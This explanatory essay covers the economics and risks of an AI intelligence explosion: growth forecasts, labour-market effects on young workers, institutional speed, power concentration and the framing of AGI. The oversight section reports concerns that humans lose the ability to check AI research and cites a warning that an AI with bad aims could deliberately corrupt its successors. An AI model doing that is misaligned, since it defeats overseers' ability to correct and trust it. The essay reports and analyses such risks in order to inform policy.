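They also doubt that AI can automate science before it automates other jobs. They judged that abstract reasoning would be enough for six of the 14 tasks in an occupational survey of medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. The other tasks included preparing tissue samples, running equipment and directing studies. AI that could do all of this could probably do most ordinary jobs too. They therefore expect several highly visible waves of automation before growth becomes explosive.

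The argument is weaker for AI research, where experiments run on computers. Epoch AI still considers an explosion driven by software alone unlikely, because AI research also needs computing power and data from experiments. If those complement research labour as strongly as equipment complements labour in American manufacturing, the self-improvement loop would fizzle out before efficiency had risen tenfold.

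Erdil and Barnett can be right about value even if Davidson and colleagues are right about acceleration. Chip design is a tiny part of the economy, so an AI company would earn much more by automating offices and warehouses. But automating chip design could do more per task to speed up later growth. Past averages are also a poor guide to what research would achieve with a thousand times the labour, since no country has tried it.

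### What a small effect today implies

AI's existing productivity gains can be real but barely raise national output. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. If the whole software sector, which is 2% of the economy, became that much more productive, total output would rise by about 0.6 to 1%, with σ at 0.5. Spread over two years, this would add at most half a percentage point to annual growth, which a mild recession or recovery could easily hide. METR's more recent controlled trial of software developers estimated smaller gains, and the confidence intervals included zero.

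Forecasts for the whole economy have been similarly modest. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 points. Acemoglu's forecast implies an economy at most 1% larger after ten years, while Aghion and Bunel's implies one about 7% larger. Both came out before coding agents were in wide use.

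AI companies' revenue suggests the opposite, since revenue at the leading ones has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If AI added 0.1% to output now and its contribution quadrupled every year, it would add 0.4% after one year, 1.6% after two, 6.4% after three and 26% after four. On that path, a small effect in the first year would not be evidence against a large one in the fourth.

AI revenue could level off if AI work became cheap while human work stayed scarce. Something similar happened with computers. Businesses adopted them almost everywhere, but information technology has made up only about 3 to 4.5% of US value added since 1985, because prices fell as quickly as use spread. Adoption also takes time. Electricity and computers each needed about 50 years to change the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race for them.

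Slow growth today is good evidence that AI cannot yet replace most workers cheaply, but weak evidence about the long run. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people always keep 3% of tasks. Growth figures can rule out the faster scenarios much sooner. If growth is still near 2% in 2030, that will rule out the scenario in which the whole economy behaves like the computer industry.

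Economic output is an even worse guide to what happens inside AI companies. If Erdil and Barnett are right, widespread job losses would give the public years of warning before a takeoff. But if abilities improve mainly in the narrow sense that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI research could accelerate sharply while the wider economy hardly changes.

Jones argues that weak links delay the economic benefits of AI but may bring the harms forward, because breaking one link can be enough to stop a whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software would add a percent or two to output, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

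## What rapid change would do to institutions, jobs and the balance of power

The damage from such an attack would depend partly on how long banks and regulators had to prepare, so speed matters even if the technology ends up the same. If a dangerous technology arrives in five years rather than 50, people have a tenth of the time to watch early versions fail, write rules and correct them.

### A century in a decade

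*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought researchers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), illustrates the problem by compressing the history of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis, which actually lasted 13 days, is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

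The danger of rapid change comes from the things that don't speed up. If everything ran ten times as fast, including human thought, the same events would just happen sooner. But if technology advanced at its historical pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, people would have about a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention, argue about it and decide what to do.

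Official procedures also add delays. In 2020, the US drug regulator held its key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to give 15 days' public notice. The table shows how much change, measured in time at today's pace, would happen during a few such processes.

| Process | Normal length | Progress twice as fast | Progress ten times as fast |
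|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice of a meeting | 15 days | 1 month | 5 months |
| Passing a law | 3 years | 6 years | 30 years |
| A university degree | 4 years | 8 years | 40 years |

If progress were ten times faster, a law that takes three years to pass would take effect after thirty years' worth of change, like a law designed for the internet of 1996 but passed in 2026. Technology as a whole may never move that fast, but the pace of AI matters most for laws about AI, and METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of AI progress has already doubled.

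AI could also help governments work faster. If it cut the three years to one, the law would be ten years out of date instead of thirty. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly, but they think human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how fast people can make good decisions. They argue that fast progress creates its own problems, but they don't claim it is worse overall than slow progress.

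Rapid change could take away people's chance to learn from mistakes. Ord points out that a feedback loop in AI research would make each new model a bigger jump from the last. If a company releases a model every four months and progress is ten times as fast, each release contains more than three years of improvement at today's pace. Society would then have little experience of moderately powerful systems before it had to deal with much more powerful ones.

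### Threats that outrun defences

Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could make AI more dangerous in three ways. New abilities could arrive faster than society can adapt to them, people could lose oversight of AI systems, and the checks that keep any one group from becoming too powerful could fail. Biological attacks, cyberattacks, disruption of the job market and loss of control over AI would become possible sooner, leaving less time to prevent them, for example by agreeing not to develop certain technologies.

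Adapting is hardest when AI speeds up the threat more than the defence. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

Suppose attackers need 12 months to design each new threat, and defenders need 12 months to design a response and another 12 to produce and distribute it. A new threat appears every year and takes two years to counter, so society is exposed to two at any time. If AI made all design work ten times as fast but left production and distribution unchanged, a new threat would appear every 1.2 months and take 13.2 months to counter, so society would be exposed to 11 at any time.

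| | Time between threats | Time to counter each one | Threats without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12 months | 24 months | 2 |
| AI speeds up design only | 1.2 months | 13.2 months | 11 |
| AI speeds up design and production | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 2 |

Defenders respond to each threat almost twice as fast as before, but they fall much further behind. The example assumes that every threat needs its own defence, but protective equipment and air disinfection work against many pathogens, so people can prepare them before they know what the next threat will be.

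The last row covers cybersecurity, where both sides work mostly with software. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace there, although organisations' slow procedures could still hold defenders back. A software company can write a fix in minutes, but it protects only the customers who install it, and a hospital may have to test it first.

The order in which AI gains abilities also matters. An AI that is good at biology is more dangerous if it arrives before reliable safeguards against misuse. Some technologies may also favour attackers however fast AI progresses. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drone swarms, which currently cost much less to build and operate than to defend against. But AI could become superhuman at a few subjects long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give society more time.

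### Fewer jobs for beginners

The US labour market shows no sign of mass layoffs. According to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026), the unemployment rate was 4% in November 2026. Weekly first-time claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, though the Thanksgiving holiday lowered the number somewhat.

Announced job cuts that companies attribute to AI are weak evidence of its effect on employment. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that one count of these cuts fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. AI's abilities did not fall and rise over those months. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), notes that some employers blame AI for cuts they are making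 for other reasons. Counts of layoffs also miss the jobs that companies leave unfilled.

Most of the evidence for an effect of AI comes from those unfilled jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used US payroll records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in occupations where AI can do more of the work and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the first group is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the second, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is level or rising where AI mainly assists them.

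The pattern is similar in France. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) describes a Banque de France study in which permanent hiring of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 8% in the least exposed. The number of young people leaving their jobs also fell. Companies that used AI intensively hired fewer young people, but their total employment did not fall significantly compared with other companies.

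Studies disagree about who is affected. In the French hiring data, the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations is 20.8 percentage points for people in their twenties but only 3.8 for those over 50, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. But IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that French job vacancies in exposed occupations have fallen behind about as much for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for entry-level ones.

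Researchers also dispute how much of this is due to AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued in January that an earlier version of the US payroll study had misdiagnosed the problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the differences appeared before AI was widely used, and that national surveys show smaller gaps. But the gap remains when they exclude technology companies and account for higher interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening well after interest rates peaked.

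Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment in June, July or August, after the class of 2026 left university. This held even when they included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Unemployment should have jumped if AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether. The finding can be consistent with the payroll data if graduates who fail to get jobs exposed to AI take other ones.

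Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, because people take longer to find jobs, not because they lose them faster. But Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural*, attribute about half of the overall fall in the US job-finding rate to workers with less exposure to AI. AI has probably slowed hiring for some office jobs, on top of a wider slowdown that has other causes.

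These effects have been gradual, and a takeoff could change that. Suppose 10% of the people in an occupation leave each year for other jobs or retirement. If employers stop hiring, the occupation shrinks by half in a little under seven years without a single layoff. If demand for the work halves in one year instead, employers have to dismiss 40 of every 100 workers. The final number of jobs is the same in both cases, but in the slow one the cost falls mostly on people who never got hired. (Leaving also becomes less common when there are fewer jobs to move to, as in France. If only 7% leave each year, halving takes almost ten years.)

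Retraining works best if change is slow enough for people to know which jobs will still exist when they finish. If AI progress were ten times faster, AI would improve as much during a two-year course as it would in twenty years at today's pace. Unemployment benefits depend on most people finding work before the payments end, and on enough others still having jobs to pay for them. DG Trésor notes that new jobs made up for the lost ones in earlier technological revolutions. But those revolutions took decades, which gave workers time to move into new jobs.

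A shortage of entry-level jobs could also cause problems later. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report that finds 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than earlier trends would predict, and warns that young people may not get the experience they need to advance. Experienced workers are doing better partly because they know things that textbooks don't teach. If companies stop training beginners and AI never learns those things, companies will eventually run short of people who know them.

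### Less human oversight of AI research

AI laboratories could face the same loss of expertise. Chan and colleagues point out that as people do less of the research, they lose the chance to notice problems and the knowledge to fix them. Until now, developers have relied on people to spot bad behaviour in a model and train it away, which stops working when people can no longer tell whether the model's work is good.

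As AI agents do more work, people also run out of time to check it. In August, OpenAI's research agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. A researcher who did nothing but check them would have about two and a half hours for each eight-hour day of agent work. With a thousand agents per researcher, that would fall to 29 seconds.

Competition makes it tempting to check even less, and the faster AI gets, the more time a company saves by removing people from the process. Suppose a round of research takes ten days, one of which goes to human review. Skipping the review saves 10% of the time. If AI then shortens the other nine days to 0.9, the round takes 1.9 days, and skipping the review saves more than half the time.

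Managers in any large organisation check only a sample of the work, and companies could use AI to check the rest. But Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and say recent models have become harder to oversee. An AI checker may also miss mistakes made by an AI built from the same model. Errors matter more in AI research than in most work because each system helps to build the next. Ord warns that a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

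AI could also speed up safety research, which might offset some of this. Whether it does depends on how much safety work produces results that people can check. If an AI proposes a better way to detect a known flaw, researchers can test the method on models that have the flaw. Testing whether a system smarter than its examiners has good intentions is much harder.

### How a short lead could become decisive

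Countries, companies and branches of government restrain one another because none of them can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. Chan and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion could end this balance. If progress became ten times as fast, a developer that stayed six months ahead of its rival would have a lead equal to five years of progress at today's pace.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a mathematical example with two economies on the same accelerating path. The leader is one unit of time ahead, and the ratio of their sizes is

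leader / follower = e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

The leader is about 2.7 times as large as the follower at the start, 20 times after one unit of time and almost 150 times after two. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same. So a small lead can become very large even if the follower does everything the leader did, equally well and only slightly later.

Inside a country, AI could let a leader take or keep power with the cooperation of fewer people. Even dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. Machines that obeyed one person could do their work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines this risk, and Chan and colleagues cite it on how automation could make it easier to seize power. The threat could come from a head of government, someone who gained control of an automated army, or a few people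 in a company with secret access to its best system. Such a regime could also last longer than earlier ones, because human supporters change their minds and die, while a government could keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of a loyal model.

Rapid change could turn a country's modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals might act before that happened. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects states to sabotage a rival's AI project if it seems close to giving that rival dominance. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country able to stop every incoming missile could launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation, so its rivals might feel pressure to strike before the defence was ready. A government might also attack a rival that has no decisive lead, because companies do most AI research in secret and the government could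 overestimate the rival's progress.

But a lead is useful only if it can be used before others catch up. A new high-tech factory usually takes one to three years to build, and one of the fastest, Tesla's in Shanghai, took ten months. A company or country with a six-month lead would lose it before finishing its first drone factory, unless AI also made construction much faster. A short lead is more dangerous when it is used for cyberattacks or to persuade important officials, because neither requires new factories.

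Knowledge also spreads. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only four months. They think this spread could help preserve the balance of power, and that new abilities could even make the world more stable if they help defenders most. But leading companies can use a new model internally before releasing it, so they may be further ahead than public models indicate.

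### What faster progress could save

Faster progress would also bring the benefits of AI sooner. If progress were ten times faster, a cure that would have taken 50 years would arrive in five. For a disease that kills a million people a year, that would save 45 million lives. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for longer and healthier lives, much greater wealth, and better ways for people to cooperate and govern themselves.

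A delay therefore has a cost, even if the benefits arrive in the end. How large a cost is worth paying depends on how much the delay reduces the danger. Suppose that delaying a takeoff by a year costs 10 million lives, because cures arrive later. The world has about 8 billion people, so the delay saves more lives on average if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than

10 million / 8 billion = 0.125%

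or one in 800. People who think that a takeoff carries a large risk, and that an extra year would be used well, will find this an easy test to pass. It is harder to pass if the careful developers wait and a careless one does not. The calculation also leaves out future generations, whom extinction would prevent from living, and every harm short of extinction.

A year's delay may put fewer than 10 million lives at stake, because many cures would still have to go through trials and then reach patients. Similar physical steps slow vaccines, so a fast takeoff could bring some dangers forward by more than the treatments for them.

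### If adoption is slow

All of this may happen more gradually if institutions are slow to adopt what AI companies invent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish advances in AI methods from the products built with them and from the adoption of those products. Organisations have to change how they work before a technology is of much use to them, and they move especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, AI's effects would take decades to spread through society even if the methods improved quickly.

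Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of French companies with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026, according to a survey by the French central bank. Only 31% of those users, or about a fifth of all companies that size, had seen productivity gains. The most common obstacle to using it more, which 38% mentioned, was a lack of uses for it. In the United States, about a quarter of businesses use AI.

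Adoption might not stay slow if AI became much more capable. A company may need years to redesign its work around a new tool, but it might need only weeks to take on an AI that can learn a job as a new employee does. "No use for it" is also a judgement about the AI of early 2026. Competition would put pressure on slow adopters. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if some countries refuse to automate while others automate and grow much faster as a result, those that refuse will be at a serious economic and military disadvantage.

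If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the effects on jobs would be much milder than in a sudden takeoff. Employers would automate over many years, retirements would absorb more of the job losses, and workers would have time to retrain. The benefits would also take longer to arrive, because institutions such as hospitals and regulators are cautious.

Slow adoption would do much less to prevent attacks. A criminal group needs only one working system, and it doesn't need approval from a hospital board or a ministry. If attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders do, slow adoption makes the problem worse.

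Slow adoption would not protect human oversight of AI research, because AI companies adopt their own systems first. By August, Anthropic's models were already doing about a quarter of its research work from a high-level prompt, while most US businesses were not using AI at all. Slow adoption could make it either harder or easier to concentrate power. Slow procurement would help prevent a leader from replacing an army or a civil service with machines, because the government would have to adopt them first. But a company that secretly used superhuman AI would have a greater advantage if everyone else adopted AI slowly.

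Slow adoption could also keep people from noticing that a takeoff had begun. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares the public to someone standing beside a road as cars pass at 200 and 300 miles an hour. The difference is enormous to the people in the cars, but the bystander may see only two very fast cars. AI already improves faster than most people can follow, so research could speed up dramatically without the public or politicians noticing a change.

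## How the term AGI and familiar comparisons can understate the change

Most people cannot see inside AI laboratories, so their expectations of a takeoff depend partly on the words that companies, forecasters and journalists use. Some researchers think the usual terms and comparisons make people expect too little, while others think talk of AGI, superintelligence and an intelligence explosion makes them expect too much. Both can be right, because the same phrase can overstate what AI does today and understate what a forecaster expects in five years. Finding out what the public believes requires surveys.

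### AGI as a finishing line

Popular accounts often present AI progress as a series of steps that ends at AGI or soon after it. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* lists single-task systems, then AGI, then superintelligence, which it calls "the final step in artificial intelligence development". The list includes no reason why one step should lead to the next, and no indication of whether the last would take a year or a century. In Good's argument, a machine as capable as its designers starts a process of self-improvement, because it can help to build its successor.

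The term "human-level" is also misleading because AI is already far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. An AI that only just met a strict definition of AGI, by matching people even at its weakest tasks, would already be superhuman at much of its work.

Some definitions of AGI are stricter than others. According to Planned Obsolescence, OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

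| Whose definition | What the AI has to do | What people could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Whether physical work counts, and how much is "most" |
| Hassabis | Show the full range of human cognitive abilities | How to test for abilities such as scientific invention |
| Legg (minimal AGI) | Do what people can typically do | Which people and which tasks are typical |

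Hassabis has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly any physicist could pass, so a system might meet Legg's minimal standard years before it passed this test. Cotra notes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the predicted wait.

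The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at least met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not run a vending machine at a profit. But she saw little value in the dispute because people so easily water down the term.

The more AI speeds up AI research, the more misleading it is to think of AGI as a finish line. If AI improved no faster after AGI than before, people who treated AGI as the main event would not be far wrong.

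### Cotra's milestones

Cotra would rather forecast events with obvious consequences, such as the arrival of a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. These systems would need robots to maintain power plants, mine quartz and make chips. Cotra thinks this could happen within five years of January 2026 and is more likely than not within ten. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He expects it to take longer because practical barriers slow everything physical. Two people who both expect AGI soon could therefore disagree by 40 years about when AI will become self-sufficient.

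In Planned Obsolescence in April 2026, Cotra proposed three milestones for AI research. Each depends on how much progress would continue if either all the people or all the AI were removed from the work. The table uses a hypothetical company that makes 100 units of progress a year with both people and AI.

| | Without people | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Today | about 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy: AI can make some progress alone | 5 | 50 |
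| Parity: losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people | 45 | 40 |
| Supremacy: progress is faster without people | 105 | 5 |

The 60 follows from METR's central estimates for Anthropic, the zero is Cotra's guess, and the other numbers are illustrative. Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. In this sequence, matching people is an intermediate stage. The milestones are hard to observe because no company will dismiss its researchers to find out how well the AI performs without them. A laboratory could test this on a small scale by giving agents some chips and a month to work without help.

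### One more worker or one more product

OpenAI's definition can understate the change because it leads readers to picture AI as a very good employee. A person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an AI that worked nonstop would do the work of about four people, even if it were no better or faster than they were. Many copies could also run at once, and each might think faster than a person. In one definition from Cunningham's collection, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, every researcher is replaced with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, though progress would rise by less because chips are scarce and some effort would be duplicated.

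Comparing AI with a worker can also make it sound more useful than it is. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval compares models with industry experts on realistic tasks from many jobs. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 matched the experts and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. A job also involves remembering last month's decisions, learning from mistakes and noticing what needs doing without being asked. A model may therefore be unable to replace even one employee in some respects while matching thousands in others.

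Laws tend to treat AI as a product. The US legal definition describes a "machine-based system" that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives people set. This describes a credit-scoring program well, but it doesn't suggest a system that could help design its own replacement. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) calls this habit an "analogy trap" and argues that lawmakers who treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure end up with overlapping and often contradictory rules.

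### The pace of the internet

*Beyond Superintelligence* (Singh and Kapoor, 2025) describes AI as "akin to electricity or the internet, whose impact will unfold gradually over decades". Trump has called it "far bigger than the internet", which makes the change sound larger but not necessarily faster.

The early internet spread only as fast as people laid cables and bought computers, while a new AI model reaches its users through connections and devices they already have. The comparison with the internet may still be quite accurate for a hospital or ministry that is slow to change how it works.

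A comparison with the internet is less useful for predicting how fast AI itself will improve. If progress became ten times as fast, a hospital that took ten years to adopt each new system would be using AI that was behind the best by a hundred years of progress at today's pace. Slow adoption and a fast takeoff can therefore happen together, and the comparison prepares people only for the slow adoption.

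In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that viewing AI as normal "is not to understate its impact", since they count electricity as a normal technology too.

### Altman's gentle singularity

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that digital superintelligence was close. He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026, and thought robots might do real-world tasks in 2027 and that robots that build other robots were not far off. Yet he also wrote that "in the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different", and that people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

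Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replies that people were already doing these things in 1000 BCE. By that standard, a decade with as much change as the last three thousand years would not be wildly different either. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (Faster, Please!) interprets Altman's title as an attempt to persuade people that the effects will be big but manageable. Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, finds the essay typical of Altman, who promotes AGI while playing down its arrival.

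Altman argues that the change will feel gentle because a singularity happens bit by bit and each wonder soon becomes routine. This works for steady exponential growth. If AI doubles in ability every year, each year brings the same proportional change. But Altman also expects progress to keep accelerating. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, the first year brings one doubling, the second 1.4 and the third 2.4. The fourth would bring infinitely many if nothing stopped the acceleration. People who had got used to the pace of the first two years would have little idea of what was coming.

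Daily life stayed fairly normal for most people in the year after the essay. In July 2026, Altman went further, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that if a singularity can begin while life still seems normal, each new AI ability can count as another sign of it. The writer Vernor Vinge used the word in 1993 to mean a point at which "our old models must be discarded". People who hear that the singularity is here but see nothing unusual may conclude that it was never much to worry about.

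### "Slow" and "continuous"

Specialists have caused some of the confusion by using the word "slow", which an outsider could easily take to mean that existing institutions will have plenty of time. Under Christiano's test, a takeoff can count as slow even if the world economy doubles in four years. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that even the slow version leads from automated science to "an unrecognizably sci-fi world within a matter of years". That version is slower because the feedback loop has to include robots, factories and chips, so people would see physical changes earlier.

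The word "continuous" causes a similar misunderstanding when people take it to mean slow. A system whose efficiency rose by 2% every day would never make a sudden jump, but after a year it would be almost 1,400 times as efficient. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper argue that AI able to replace a laboratory's whole staff could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

Both labels work well enough for people who are comparing two forecasts and know the numbers. For anyone else, "a takeoff of about three years" is just as short and much harder to misunderstand.

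### One forecast in three framings

In April 2026, Cotra roughly forecast that AI could keep AI research going without people by about 2028, would matter more to that research than people do by about 2030, and would do it better without people than with them by about 2031. The table shows this forecast in three common forms.

| Framing | The forecast in that form | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
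| Finishing line | AI reaches human level in research around 2030. | AI could be well beyond people a year later. |
| Familiar technology | AI becomes as important to researchers as the internet. | There is no date, and AI would be doing the research itself. |
| Explosion | Millions of AI researchers make human ones useless by 2031. | Cotra is unsure of the dates, and robots and factories would take longer. |

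The explosion framing is the only one that gives a sense of the speed, but it makes a rough guess sound like a schedule.

### When all AI is "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order that requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents and public statements. A week earlier, he had told the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

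The text of Donald Trump's order, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law, so the term includes programs that recommend films.

Until then, "superintelligence" had meant a possible future technology, distinct from everything already on sale. In Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*, the AI professor David Krueger explains that the word refers to vastly superhuman AI, which would be very hard or impossible to control. If it also covers film recommendations, a warning that companies are about to build superintelligence makes no sense, because they built it years ago. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, which would mean banning all AI if the word is used as it is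 in the order.

"Artificial intelligence" was never a precise term either. Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as marketing from the start. The computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would cover the varied problems they hoped to work on in 1956 and appeal to a funder. Today the term covers chess programs, translation software and systems that predict the shapes of proteins. The order makes a word that had been more useful vague in the same way.

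Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics, objects in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* that the new name, "Super Intelligence", exaggerates what AI can do now. The name could also lower expectations of actual superintelligence, because people whose "Super Intelligence" makes mistakes like booking the wrong flight may not find a forecast of superintelligence very alarming.

The new name has spread unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both the old and new terms on the same State Department page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve the new term for language models at or near superintelligence, which would restore much of the old distinction. Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal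 definition.

### The case that the talk exaggerates

Companies that need billions of dollars for chips benefit if investors believe an intelligence explosion is near. After Anthropic reported in June 2026 on how much of its code Claude writes, the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) spread across social media. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes the rush that followed. OpenAI announced that it too saw early signs of self-improvement, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened a laboratory devoted to it. The analyst Michael Spencer noticed that the latest very large seed rounds, the first money investors put into a company, were going to start-ups focused on self-improvement.

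The management professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's report. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) is harsher about Altman and compares many of his statements to "hustles" or "pitches".

Exaggeration does harm beyond wasted investment. *RSI Is the New AGI* says fully autonomous self-improvement is distant and warns that unrealistic fears could lead governments to pause research that would do a lot of good.

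Some of the industry's claims look inflated. Altman wrote in his essay that scientists reported being two or three times as productive as before AI. Hanson asked why their wages had not risen as much. Wages can lag behind productivity for years, so this does not refute the claim, but METR's work also gives reasons to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity. Still, METR has no AI to sell, and it concluded that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so the acceleration is more than marketing.

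Companies can also benefit from understatement. Zvi reads the end of Altman's essay as a promise that everything is under control, and so as an argument against regulation. A company may want investors to expect a revolution and regulators to expect nothing unusual, so readers can't tell from its financial motives alone whether it is overstating or understating the change.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a deeper objection, which would hold even if every company were honest. They published AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) after OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had revived the debate about whether AGI already existed. Its subtitle on AI as Normal Technology is "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts." According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2025), they reason that AI's effects depend on how it spreads over the long term, not on sudden breakthroughs.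 For example, some people, including the economist Tyler Cowen, called o3 AGI. If they were right, AGI arrived in the spring of 2025 without disrupting most people's work.

Cotra also avoids the term AGI, but she does so because it makes the future sound too tame. The two sides disagree about whether anything important can happen before AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for AI laboratories, which adopt their own systems first. The threshold at which the self-improvement loop can sustain itself could matter there, even though nobody would see a sudden jump on the day it was crossed.

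*VET* (Morris, 2026) offers a way to sort such disputes. It compares narratives of hype, doom, denial and normalcy by valence (whether AI is good or bad), effectiveness and trajectory. Someone who expects AI to cure every disease and someone who expects it to kill everybody disagree completely about valence, but they can agree on how powerful AI will become and how soon.

### The missing quadrant

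Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, similarly argue that AI executives and some of their fiercest critics both assume superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. At the opposite extreme are people who want to keep existing institutions as they are and make the technology fit them. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both AI's potential and the obstacles seriously, and they have founded a research organisation, STABL, to do so.

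Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. One side predicts that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, and the other objects that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the objection but ask what would make trials faster, for instance whether computer simulations could replace some of the tests and which rules stand in the way.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. Most existing tests use tasks with easily checked answers. The researchers see a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones, so they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test with better models, which could show whether the gap is closing.

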